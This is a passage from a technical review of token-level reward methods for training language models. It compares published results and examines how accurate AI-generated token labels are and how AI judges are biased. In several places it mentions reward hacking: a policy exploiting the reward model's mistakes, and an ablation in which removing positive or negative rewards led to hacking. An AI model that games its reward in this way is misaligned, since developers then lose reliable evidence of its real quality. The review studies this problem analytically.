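In the published experiments, policies trained with token rewards usually beat policies trained with ordinary PPO. The reason is harder to establish, because token-level training both spreads the reward over the answer and adds the judgement of a stronger model, which the PPO baseline never gets. Researchers can attribute the improvement to the token rewards only if the baseline also gets the stronger model's judgement.

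### Token rewards from GPT-4's rewrites

*TLCR* tested its graded token rewards on a Llama-2-7B policy. The main test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training | Reward | First turn | Second turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 4.78 | 3.01 | 3.90 |
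| Ordinary PPO | one score per answer | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.68 |
| ReMax | one score per answer | 5.66 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| FIGA | fixed token weights | 5.11 | 3.57 | 4.35 |
| Ordinary PPO on GPT-4's rewrites | one score per answer | 4.90 | 3.53 | 4.21 |
| PPO with token rewards | −1, 0 or +1 | 5.47 | 4.30 | 4.89 |
| PPO with token rewards | graded from −1 to +1 | 5.71 | 4.38 | 5.04 |

Models trained with graded token rewards score 0.36 points higher than those trained with ordinary PPO, and models trained with fixed token rewards score 0.21 points higher. The strongest baseline is ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm without PPO's value function. ReMax and graded rewards score almost the same on the first turn, so the lead of graded rewards comes almost entirely from the second turn.

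ReMax, which has no value function, did slightly better than the PPO baseline, so PPO's value function may have learned little. Token labels help most when that happens, and they might have produced a smaller gain over a better-tuned PPO baseline.

The paper doesn't report the spread across the three runs, and 80 conversations is a small test, so the 0.15-point difference between fixed and graded rewards could be due to chance. A larger test, AlpacaEval, supports the ranking. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and preferred the policy trained with graded rewards over ordinary PPO 77.2% of the time, over ReMax 66.7% and over the fixed-reward version 60.8%.

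Human annotators also preferred the policy trained with graded token rewards. Five annotators read answers to 100 prompts from four policies (supervised fine-tuning only, ordinary PPO, fixed token rewards and graded token rewards) and picked the best answer to each prompt. The policy with graded rewards got 45.2% of the votes, compared with 25% in an even split. This is the most important check in the paper because GPT-4 wrote the rewrites and judged the other two tests. But the prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, so the vote doesn't show whether people would prefer this policy on other kinds of questions.

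The control that scored 4.21 tests whether GPT-4's help alone could explain the improvement. *TLCR* paired each rejected answer with GPT-4's rewrite of it, trained an ordinary reward model on those pairs, and then ran ordinary PPO. The policy therefore learned from GPT-4's corrections only through a single score per answer. It scored lower than the policy trained on the original human preferences, and 0.83 points lower than the policy that got graded token rewards from the same rewrites.

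This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any use of GPT-4's rewrites would have improved the policy. It is weaker evidence that the standard recipe needs token rewards, because near-identical pairs may be poor training data for an ordinary reward model, which would make the control unusually weak. During reinforcement learning, that model has to score answers that differ in topic coverage, structure and tone, but training pairs that differ in only a few words seldom vary in those ways.

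### An experiment in which the rewrites made the difference

Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an older model of the same size, and their results divide up quite differently. They used AlpacaFarm (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of data and reference methods for testing training methods cheaply. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge model picks the policy's answer over one from Davinci003, a 2022 OpenAI model.

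Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.5%. Training an ordinary reward model on Claude 2's rewrites raised the win rate to 51.2%, and having the reward model also score individual tokens raised it to 51.6%. The rewrites thus account for 4.7 points of the gain and the token rewards for 0.4.

Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points. On AlpacaFarm's 805 test prompts, this is about one standard error, a measure of how much the result would typically vary with a different sample of prompts. A gain of 0.4 points corresponds to about three prompts, so the experiment provides practically no evidence that token rewards improved the answers. Even the 4.7-point gain isn't secure. If the win rates vary independently, the standard error of the difference between two of them is

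$$\sqrt{1.8^2 + 1.8^2} \approx 2.5$$

and the gain is 1.8 times that, just short of the usual threshold of two. Because all the policies answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison could give a narrower margin.

The baseline figure may also come from different judges than the new method's figure, in which case some of the gain may reflect the change of judge. Xu and colleagues say that Claude judged the answers, but in the caption of their results table they credit the other models' results to Dubois and colleagues, who used a pool of 13 judges made by prompting OpenAI models in different ways. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 46.8% with that pool, close to the 46.5% in the newer table.

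Longer answers could also explain part of the improvement. In AlpacaFarm, ordinary PPO more than doubled the average length of answers, and both the human annotators and the AI judges tended to prefer longer ones. Claude 2's rewrites often add more text than they remove, so a reward model that learns from them may reward length even more. Xu and colleagues don't report how long their policies' answers were.

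An AI judge may also disagree with people. When Dubois and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on simulated preferences, its win rate with AI judges rose from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human judges preferred it in 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% before PPO. A five-point gain with Claude as the only judge could likewise disappear with human judges.

Token rewards may still have sped up training. PPO reached its best performance in two hours with the token-level reward model and in four hours with the standard recipe. But the two setups used different training pairs as well as different kinds of reward, and the paper gives no training time for rewritten pairs with a single overall score. Better training pairs could speed up PPO by themselves if they make the overall score more accurate.

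### Why did rewrites help in one study and hurt in the other?

Both studies tested ordinary PPO on rewritten answers, with opposite results:

| Training pairs | Reward | *TLCR*, MT-Bench score | Xu and colleagues, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | one score per answer | 4.68 | 46.5% |
| Rewrites | one score per answer | 4.21 | 51.2% |
| Rewrites | token rewards | 5.04 | 51.6% |

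GPT-4 saw the answer people had chosen and Claude 2 did not, which might have limited GPT-4's rewrites. The chosen answers came from a dataset published in 2022, so copying from them could make a rewrite worse than what GPT-4 would have written by itself. Claude 2 was free to add whatever it knew. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline that scored 4.68 learned from the same chosen answers and still did better.

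Noise in the original labels is a more promising explanation. Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of their simulated preferences to imitate the inconsistency of human annotators. The win rate of Xu and colleagues' baseline suggests that they trained on those labels. If so, a quarter of their original pairs were reversed, whereas every rewrite counted as an improvement, so replacing the pairs would have removed a lot of noise.

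Other results from AlpacaFarm show how much label noise can matter. With a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator and no reversed labels, the PPO policy won 50% of comparisons judged by humans, up from 43% with the noisy labels. This seven-point gain came without rewrites or token rewards. *TLCR* started from real human preferences, which are also noisy but contain no deliberate reversals, so its rewrites had less noise to remove.

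The size of the edits probably matters too. Some of Claude 2's rewrites make the answer 50% longer, which gives an ordinary reward model an obvious difference to learn from. The model may learn that detailed answers are better, a rule that is useful for scoring almost any answer and that AI judges also tend to follow. If GPT-4 kept more closely to its instruction to change little, an ordinary reward model would have learned less from its rewrites.

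No one has tested these explanations directly. A good experiment would use the same policy, judge and original pairs throughout, and vary only the annotator's access to the chosen answer. It would also add the row missing from the table, which is for token rewards learned from the original preferences. The loss used by Xu and colleagues needs only a better and a worse answer, so it could also be used to train token scores on those pairs. Without that row, we can't tell whether token rewards need rewrites to work.

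### Adding a critic's labels to the overall score

Cao and colleagues kept the overall score and added labels from a critic that marks good or bad passages. In most of their experiments, GPT-3.5 was the critic and GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, was the policy. In others, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was both.

| Task and policy | Measure | Ordinary PPO | With the critic's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
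| Positive sentiment, GPT-2 large | positive continuations of negative prompts | 43.1% | 59.1% |
| Positive sentiment, GPT-2 large | positive continuations of neutral prompts | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Less toxicity, GPT-2 large | chance of a toxic text among 25 attempts | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| Less toxicity, Llama 2 | chance of a toxic text among 25 attempts | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, GPT-2 large | score from the reward model | 3.25 | 3.88 |

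The sentiment gain is large on negative prompts, which left room for improvement. The measurement is fairly convincing because the test used a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward. However, the GPT-2 baselines for sentiment and toxicity come from earlier papers, so the policies may also differ in their training data or settings. The Llama 2 comparison is more reliable because Cao and colleagues appear to have trained both versions themselves. Their learning curves, which include their own PPO runs, also show faster progress with the critic's labels.

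The policy trained with the critic's labels had an average worst-case toxicity of 0.050, compared with 0.081 for the policy trained with Wu and colleagues' sentence-level rewards. Those rewards came from scoring unfinished texts with the Perspective classifier. Perspective also scored the outputs in this test, which should have favoured the policy trained only on Perspective's scores.

Even more surprisingly, a policy trained on the critic's labels without the overall score did better on Perspective than ordinary PPO, which had trained directly on the Perspective score. Marking the toxic words may have made learning much easier. Or the policy may have avoided toxic words by writing blandly, which also lowers the Perspective score.

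To test whether extra rewards would help regardless of which tokens received them, Cao and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment with labels on random tokens. They matched the share of labelled tokens to a running average of the critic's share. The random labels gave no benefit, so the content of the labels matters, not just the number of rewards.

They conclude that the gain came mainly from accurate credit assignment. But the random labels removed information about both where the toxic words are and which texts are toxic. The critic gives toxic texts more penalties, whereas in the control a harmless text was as likely to get a penalty as a toxic one. A stricter control would keep the number of penalties in each text and shuffle only their positions. If that also helped, part of the benefit would come from having a second signal about whether the whole text is toxic.

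In the toxicity training, the policy wrote at most 50 tokens at a time, so the final score was never far from the words it concerned. Part of the improvement therefore plausibly came from the critic providing a second opinion. The critic's penalties also widen the gap in reward between toxic and harmless texts, which makes the KL penalty relatively weaker. Multiplying the overall score by a constant would have tested this effect.

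**Equal computation.** A critic that reads every answer adds computation to each training step, so Cao and colleagues compared training with and without the critic at the same amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations. With Llama 2 as both critic and policy, training with the critic still reduced toxicity more. Short texts make this a demanding test, because the critic's instructions and examples are much longer than the text it has to label. Cao and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for summaries.

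### A higher score on the reward being optimised

The summary result needs more caution because the table measures it with the same reward the policy was trained to raise. That reward comes from a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 92,000 human comparisons, which matched the human choice in 76% of the validation pairs. A policy that exploited the model's mistakes would also score higher.

ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, moved in the opposite direction. On ROUGE-L, the policy scored 26.97 after supervised fine-tuning, 22.11 after ordinary PPO and 20.17 with the critic's labels. Cao and colleagues argue that ROUGE is unreliable and that the reward model agrees with people more often. This is reasonable, since a good summary can use different words from the reference, but it doesn't rule out reward hacking.

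The human evaluation is better evidence that the summaries improved. Five raters scored 200 sets of summaries for coverage, coherence, factual accuracy and overall quality. The policy trained with the critic's labels came first on every measure. Its lead was clearest on factual accuracy, and the critic's prompt lists factual errors among the flaws to mark. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.65 and 0.74 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

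Both policies trained for a single pass over 30,000 posts, so the comparison shows that the critic's labels helped the policy learn more from a fixed number of posts. With longer training, ordinary PPO might have caught up or started to exploit the reward model.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues used ROUGE as the overall reward. The critic's labels did not significantly speed up the rise in the policy's ROUGE score, but they considerably sped up the rise in its score from the preference model, whose standard is closer to the critic's own. If the labels only helped the policy work out which tokens had earned the reward, they should have helped with ROUGE too.

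This is one of the clearest signs that token labels not only solve the credit assignment problem but also pass on GPT-3.5's criteria for a good summary. That is useful when those criteria are better than the overall reward, as they probably are when that reward is ROUGE, but it also changes the goal of training.

### Labels based on written critiques

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments, with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 policies. Their reward model writes a critique of each answer before listing its good and poor passages. The table compares it with ordinary PPO and with a version in which GPT-4o labelled passages without first reasoning or writing a critique.

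| Task | Measure | Ordinary PPO | Labels without critiques | Labels with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code | average share of problems solved | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Open-ended questions | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Open-ended questions | MT-Bench | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |
| Science questions | ARC-Challenge | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |

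The full method has the best score in every row of the paper's table. Most of the gains are modest, and the paper's text exaggerates two of them. The text reports a lead of 6.7 ROUGE-L points over PPO on summaries, but the scores in the table differ by 2.9 points on the same scale. It also reports a gain of 3.6 points on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark with stricter tests, but the table gives 61.0% for PPO and 61.6% for the full method, a difference of one problem out of 164. The gains on the other programming benchmarks are larger, up to 5.8 points on MBPP+.

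Without critiques, the method still beat PPO on three of the five measures but did worse on code and AlpacaEval. It also solved fewer code problems than the policy did before this training (61.1%). Token rewards can therefore make a policy worse, and label quality matters more than how finely the labels divide the answer.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result from another baseline, a policy trained with rewards for separate steps or parts of an answer. Its reward was finer than a single score, but the policy did slightly worse than ordinary PPO on both summaries (0.254) and code (60.3%).

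The critiques make the gain harder to attribute, because PPO's reward model returns a number without writing one. Writing a critique first might also make a single overall score more accurate. The paper doesn't include a reward model that writes the same critique and then gives one score, so the benefit of writing a critique can't be separated from that of token rewards.

The closest comparison is with ILF, which also starts from written feedback but uses it to produce improved answers, then trains the policy to imitate them. ILF scored 0.259 on summaries, 62.3% on code and 30.1 on AlpacaEval, slightly below ordinary PPO on all three. So written feedback doesn't guarantee an improvement over PPO, although ILF's lower scores may be partly due to replacing reinforcement learning with imitation.

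For code, GPT-4o had the further advantage of seeing the test results, while the baseline's reward model learned from pairs that treated programs by GPT-4o as good and programs by GPT-3.5 as bad. Some of the 3.6-point average gain may therefore come from the test results. The paper omits a natural baseline, which is to skip the reward model and reward the policy whenever its program passes the tests that come with the training problems.

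The summary experiment offers some evidence that the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o's preferences. When Wang and colleagues took the labels from human feedback instead, the policy scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which compares summaries with human writing. That was almost the same as with GPT-4o's labels, and both versions beat ordinary PPO. This makes it more likely that the marked passages themselves are useful, at least for short summaries.

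They also report that training on summaries converged 22% faster than PPO, while each step took 11% longer. If "faster" means 22% fewer steps, total training time falls by about 13%. This saving is smaller than the halving in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but it accounts for the slower steps.

Repeating the experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from a different developer, also produced gains. The average share of programming problems solved rose from 42.4% with PPO to 45.3%, ROUGE-L on summaries from 0.230 to 0.240, and the AlpacaEval score from 19.6 to 29.4. Much of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect a weak PPO baseline, since direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 26.2.

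### Are there newer or larger tests?

It is hard to find independent replications of these four studies, published null results, or tests of the same methods on policies above 8 billion parameters. Some may exist in less visible places, and failed attempts often go unpublished. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still lists rewriting and critique by a strong model among the main sources of token rewards. But the rewriting and marking studies it describes date from 2024, and its more recent example uses a language model to label the steps of mathematical solutions.

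These results are of limited use to a developer in 2026 because the policies are old. With graded token rewards, Llama-2-7B reached 5.04 on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues used for open-ended questions, scored 6.87 before they trained it. Their method added 0.71 points, compared with 0.56 for ordinary PPO. A stronger policy makes fewer of the plain errors that an annotator can easily mark, so the benefit may shrink. It could also grow, because stronger policies write longer answers, and a single score gives less information about each part of a long answer. No one has properly tested either possibility with a current model as both the annotator and the source of the baseline's preferences.

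## How accurate are AI-made token labels?

Suppose an annotator model marks "iron" as the mistake in the answer about the Earth's crust. People might agree with the mark, a reward model trained on many such marks might reproduce it, and a policy trained against that reward model might list the right elements more often. Researchers have used each of these outcomes as evidence that token labels are accurate, but any one can occur without the others. A reward model can reproduce labels that people would reject, and people can agree with every label on an answer even though its worst mistake is unlabeled. A policy can also improve for reasons unrelated to whether the labels are right.

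### What does an accuracy of 81.4% measure?

*TLCR* tested its classifier, which is built on Llama-2-7B, on held-out answers that GPT-4 had labelled through the same rewriting procedure. The classifier predicted 81.4% of the labels correctly. This figure measures how well the classifier predicts GPT-4's edits. *TLCR* presents it as evidence that the classifier is aligned with human preferences at the token level, but no person labelled any of these tokens, because such fine labels are hard to collect from people.

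It is also hard to tell whether 81.4% is a good result, because *TLCR* doesn't specify how neutral tokens count. In the Earth's crust pair, 94 of the 120 tokens are neutral, so a classifier that called every token neutral would be 78% accurate. If only edited tokens counted, a classifier that called them all positive would be right on 18 of 26, or 69%. The real test set has a different mix of labels, so neither baseline applies exactly, but they show how much an accuracy figure depends on that mix.

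The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gives a clearer example. On open-ended questions, 46% of the tokens it marked as negative were also negative in GPT-4o's labels (its precision), and it found 22% of GPT-4o's negative tokens (its recall). Suppose GPT-4o labels 100 tokens out of 1,000 as negative. Those rates then give roughly these counts:

| | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: not negative |
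|---|---|---|
| Reward model: negative | 22 | 26 |
| Reward model: not negative | 78 | 874 |

The reward model labels 896 of 1,000 tokens correctly, an accuracy of 89.6%. A model that never marked a token as negative would score higher, at 90%, even though it would miss every fault and the reward model finds at least some.

The F1 score avoids this by ignoring the 874 tokens that both models left alone. It combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

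$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward model gets an F1 of 0.30, while the model that marks nothing gets 0.

### High approval with low recall

Wang and colleagues report three checks on their labels, with very different results:

| Task | Quotations not found in the answer | Precision on negative tokens | Recall on negative tokens | Approval by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.9% | 84% | 71% | 94% |
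| Summaries | 1.3% | 58% | 43% | 86% |
| Open-ended questions | 2.5% | 46% | 22% | 82% |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first column covers only copying. Precision and recall compare the trained reward model with GPT-4o. For the last column, people judged whether the spans the reward model selected were correct and whether its critique justified them.

In a hypothetical answer with ten weak phrases of equal length, GPT-4o lists four, because its prompt asks for only the most essential ones. The reward model lists two, one of which is also on GPT-4o's list. Measured against that list, the reward model's precision is 50% and its recall is 25%, close to the results for open-ended questions. A person who checks its two phrases would approve of both, because both are weak. Those approval ratings wouldn't show that the reward model gave the other eight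 weak phrases a neutral label.

Three annotators with relevant expertise judged 100 examples per task. If each example counts once, the standard error on 82% is about 4 points, so the gap between open-ended questions and summaries could easily be due to chance. The gap between open-ended questions and code is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is less likely to be. The annotators also read the critique along with the spans, and a plausible explanation can make a doubtful span look right. Having them mark the answer before they saw the model's spans would have been a stronger test, and would also have shown which spans the model missed.

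Wang and colleagues also report that fewer than 3% of GPT-4o's annotations were incorrect. They don't explain who judged these annotations or by what standard. People rejected up to 18% of the trained model's output, so either that smaller model adds many errors of its own or the annotations were checked more leniently.

Some of the disagreement between the two models is only about where spans begin and end. On open-ended questions, the reward model listed 528 poor spans and GPT-4o listed 812. Wang and colleagues count 167 exact matches and 274 partial overlaps. If no span is counted as both, 84% of the reward model's poor spans overlapped with one of GPT-4o's, although fewer than half of the marked tokens matched.

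### How closely do people agree?

The Mercury sentence from the first section shows how much boundaries can matter. One annotator highlights "largest" and another highlights "the largest planet in the solar system". Both have found the only mistake, but if the first annotator's label is the reference, the second has a precision of one in seven, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.25.

Studies by Wu and colleagues and by CH-Wang and colleagues found that real annotators also differ in this way. A low F1 against one person's highlights is therefore weak evidence against an AI annotator, because a second person might score no higher.

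In a fair comparison, several people and several models would mark the same answers independently. If the models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, the models' labels are as good as another person's by that standard. Neither *TLCR* nor Wang and colleagues made this comparison.

AI models can match people closely when labelling whole texts, which doesn't require finding boundaries. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. To label the training data, the developers had several Qwen models vote on each text, and the combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set labelled by people. That is a good result for deciding whether a text is unsafe, but it doesn't measure whether a model can tell where the text becomes unsafe.

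Even for whole texts, the score depends on whose judgement serves as the reference. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which a developer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. The model's judgements are the same in both modes, but the people who labelled the two benchmarks had different thresholds for calling a prompt unsafe.

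To find these controversial texts, the Qwen Team split the training data in half and trained two models on one half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one model was stricter than the other. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial if the two models disagreed on it. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

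A similar check could be useful for tokens. In *TLCR*, disputed and neutral tokens can both get a reward of zero. Giving disputed tokens a separate label would let a developer leave them out of training.

### Are factual errors easier to locate than preferences?

A labeler can check a factual error against something, such as a source document, a calculation or a failed test, but often can't do this for a preference. If checkable faults are easier to locate, reward models should reproduce the labels for those faults more accurately.

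Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give each token of a mathematical solution a probability of being wrong. They call the method TokenHD and describe it in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The table compares their largest detector with the reward model of Wang and colleagues, which also has 8 billion parameters. The F1 scores for code, summaries and open-ended questions are calculated from the precision and recall figures above.

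| Task | Source of the reference labels | F1 on faulty tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-4o, shown the test results | 0.77 |
| Mathematics (Math-500) | GPT-5 and o3 | 0.65 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o, shown the original post | 0.49 |
| Open-ended questions | GPT-4o | 0.30 |

The order fits the idea that checkable faults are easier to locate. Human approval also fits it, ranging from 94% for code down to 82% for open-ended questions. So does the audit in *PRO-Step*, which found much higher agreement for answers than for intermediate reasoning.

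However, the comparison is loose. The mathematics score covers only solutions that contain an error, so false alarms in correct solutions can't lower it. Min and colleagues report those separately, and the detector left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unmarked. The two research groups also used different annotators and instructions. The limits on how many spans GPT-4o should list probably lowered the scores for summaries and open-ended questions.

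Errors can be hard to find even when they can be checked. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.47 on the mathematics problems, while o4-mini reached 0.71. A stronger annotator can do much better on these problems because they have right answers. It's less clear that one would help with preferences, since two careful readers may never agree on them.

### Combining repeated critiques

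Min and colleagues used weaker models to label the training data because GPT-5 and o3 were too expensive to use on a large scale. Four critic models read each solution several times and quoted the passages they judged to be wrong. A token's score from each critic was the fraction of attempts in which the critic marked it, so a token marked in three of four attempts scored 0.75.

Many of the quotations did not match the solution at first, mostly because the critics had changed the formatting of a formula or a paragraph break. A program asked o4-mini for the original wording of each unmatched quotation and checked whether the result appeared in the solution, for up to three rounds. Afterward, 98.1% of the quotations matched.

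| Critic | Quotations that matched before repair | F1 on Math-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 83% | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1 copied passages most accurately but located errors less well than QwQ-32B, which misquoted more than half the time. A low rate of unmatched quotations therefore isn't evidence that an annotator chose the right passages. The program checks only that a repaired quotation occurs somewhere in the solution, so the repair step can select a passage the critic didn't mean.

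The next step combines the four critics. Write $\bar a_i^{\,k}$ for critic $k$'s average score on token $i$ and $w_k$ for that critic's weight. The training label is

$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k\,\bar a_i^{\,k}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k = 1$$

With equal weights, weaker critics can outvote the best one. Suppose o4-mini marks a token as wrong every time, GPT-4.1 does so half the time and the other two critics never do. The label is 0.375, below the threshold of 0.5. With weights of 0.6 for o4-mini and 0.2 for GPT-4.1, the label would be 0.7.

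Min and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced reference labels on a small validation set. Equal weights gave an average F1 of 0.60, worse than o4-mini alone, which scored at least 0.68 on each of the four mathematics benchmarks. Fitted weights raised the average to 0.78. Using only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini raised the equal-weight average to 0.70 but hardly changed the fitted-weight average.

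A detector trained on the weighted labels also did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone, so the weaker critics helped once their influence was small enough. But the reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so an F1 of 0.78 measures agreement with those two models. Errors that all of the models miss will go undetected no matter how many critiques a program combines.

Min and colleagues used two other checks to help with such errors. They discarded every training solution that had a wrong final answer but no marked error, since it must contain an error, and every solution in which no token's combined score reached 0.5. Both filters remove bad labels, but they also remove the solutions whose errors are hardest to find, so the detector trains on few of them.

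People then rated a sample of the reference labels from 1 to 5. For mathematics and science, the labels scored 4.69 for accuracy (whether the marked passages were wrong) and 4.57 for completeness (whether they covered the major errors). This check is more informative than the approval ratings for Wang and colleagues' reward model because it covers completeness. But the raters had help from Gemini-3.1-Pro, so their judgements weren't fully independent of AI.

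**Rare errors.** The imbalance that makes accuracy misleading also affects the detector's training loss. If a tenth of the tokens are wrong, the detector can get a low loss by predicting a small probability of error everywhere. Min and colleagues therefore weight the loss on wrong tokens by the share of right ones, and the loss on right tokens by the share of wrong ones. In a 1,000-token solution with 100 wrong tokens, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.9 and each right one a weight of 0.1, so both groups have a total weight of 90. This weighting improved detection on all four benchmarks.

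A small detector trained on the critics' labels can do better than most of those critics. The 0.6-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.64 on Math-500, up from 0.10 before training, and beat every critic except o4-mini. But it also had more false alarms, marking about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4.1 and less for the other critics.

The detector's accuracy also depended on which model wrote the solutions. It was trained on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the largest version's F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.41 on Math-500 solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash. Adding Gemini's mathematics solutions and programs by both models to the training data raised that score only to 0.42. The same additional data raised the F1 on programs by GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.74 on one benchmark and from 0.41 to 0.70 on another.

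Min and colleagues suggest that the detector's scores could serve as token rewards. The drop on Gemini's solutions is a concern for this use, because reinforcement learning changes the policy whose outputs the detector would score.

### Planting the errors

Another way to get accurate error locations is to insert the errors deliberately, so that no annotator has to find them. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) uses FAVA, a synthetic dataset of texts with inserted errors and a record of every change. If an edit replaces "November" with "October", the new word gets a negative label and the unchanged words get positive ones.

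Planting errors is roughly the rewriting method in reverse. A rewrite starts with a faulty answer and repairs it, so it can miss errors, make unnecessary changes or attribute an error to later sentences as well. Planting starts with a better text and adds an error at a known location. Making a correct statement false is also easier than correcting a false one, because a model can change "smallest" to "largest" without first having to find a mistake.

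The labels can still be wrong in two ways. An inserted change may be harmless, for example if it replaces a word with a synonym. The original text may contain errors, which then count as correct. Huang and colleagues expect that cleaner insertions would reduce the noise in their labels.

A greater concern is that planted errors may differ from the ones a policy makes. A policy that wrongly lists iron among the top three elements goes on to write about iron, so the mistake fits the surrounding text. A planted error can clash with the text around it, which makes it easier to detect. Min and colleagues avoided synthetic errors for a related reason, arguing that such errors cover a limited range of patterns and may not reflect how models fail.

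Huang and colleagues train the language model itself, rather than a separate reward model, to classify each token as faithful to a source document or not. Their method, TOPL, changes only a small set of weights added to the model. After training, they discard the classifier's output layer, keep the added weights and use the model to write summaries as usual.

They tested the resulting models on 11 summarization datasets that played no part in training. A separate fact-checking model scored every sentence from 0 to 1 for consistency with the source. The table compares TOPL with imitation training and with a version that labels each summary as a whole:

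| Model | Imitation | One label per summary | Token labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.873 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 | 0.814 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.822 | 0.816 | 0.840 |

Token labels did better than whole-summary labels on all three models, and the training objective was otherwise much the same. The two versions adapted different layers of Qwen and Gemma, which may explain some of the difference on those two models. They adapted the same layers of Llama, where the gap was largest.

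The lead over imitation is only one or two points, and on Llama another token-level method scored slightly higher than TOPL (0.866). On held-out examples from FAVA, TOPL scored lower than imitation with Gemma (0.812 against 0.837). Still, the results on the 11 new datasets suggest that what a model learns from planted errors can carry over to its own summaries.

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on machine translations with existing word-level quality annotations, which don't depend on planted errors. On new texts in the same language pairs, the model's translations scored 0.930 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.919 after imitation training.

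### Does a better policy prove that the labels are right?

Huang and colleagues repeated their summarization training with random labels. Llama and Gemma became much less faithful to the source, as expected if accurate labels matter. But Qwen3-8B did better than before training. Earlier work had also found that Qwen models can improve with spurious training signals.

An improved policy is therefore weak evidence that its labels were accurate, at least without a random-label control. Cao and colleagues ran this control for their critic and found that random labels didn't help, but their policy in that experiment was GPT-2 large. The Qwen result is a reason to repeat the control with each new model family.

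Closer agreement between a reward model and its annotator doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on labels that GPT-4o produced after reasoning and writing a critique, and another on labels it produced directly. Their results on open-ended questions point in opposite directions:

| | With critiques | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on positive tokens | 0.52 | 0.60 |
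| F1 on negative tokens | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Policy's AlpacaEval score | 34.7 | 28.6 |

The reward model that matched its reference labels better produced the worse policy. This may be because labels made without reasoning depend more on surface features, which a small model can easily imitate. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether both reward models were scored against the same reference labels, so the F1 scores may not be strictly comparable. A judge model directly compared the two sets of spans and chose those from the version with critiques 53% of the time, against 38% for the other set.

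### How many tokens should have a label?

In the summary experiment by Wang and colleagues, dense labels on about 70% of tokens barely raised the policy's ROUGE-L, while spans covering about 30% raised it considerably. They conclude that the choice of spans matters more than how much text the labels cover. Dense labels also required more GPT-4o output, at about 273 tokens per answer for open-ended questions, compared with 40 for spans.

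The experiment changed the labeling task as well as the number of labels, though. For the dense version, GPT-4o had to judge every word separately, which could have made its labels worse.

The dense version also looks better on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of a summary with that of the reference. With dense labels, the policy improved from 0.875 to 0.888, though it still trailed ordinary PPO (0.893) and the span version (0.902).

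TOPL labels every token in a text as positive or negative and still improves the model, so dense labels aren't harmful in themselves. Its positive label means only that nobody corrupted the token, which is true and harmless for a word like "the". In reinforcement learning, however, a positive label on "the" is a reward, and the policy can get more reward by writing more such words.

Huang and colleagues also found that changing the share of negative labels from a third to two thirds made little difference with Qwen3-8B, but training on positive labels alone gave clearly worse results than a balanced set of similar size. Similarly, in *TLCR*'s reinforcement learning ablation, removing either the positive or the negative rewards led to reward hacking.

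A cleaner test of density would randomly remove half of Wang and colleagues' span labels. The remaining labels would be as accurate as before, so any change in the policy would come from having fewer of them.

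## What does the reward model inherit from its annotator?

A reward model trained on an annotator's labels may reproduce the annotator's factual errors and wording preferences as well as its good judgement. If a related AI model then evaluates the trained policy, it may share those errors and preferences and score outputs that reflect them as improvements. Researchers have measured this bias in AI judges, though mostly outside token-level training. Claims about how much a token-level reward model inherits from its annotator still rest largely on argument.

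### Mistakes that more data won't fix

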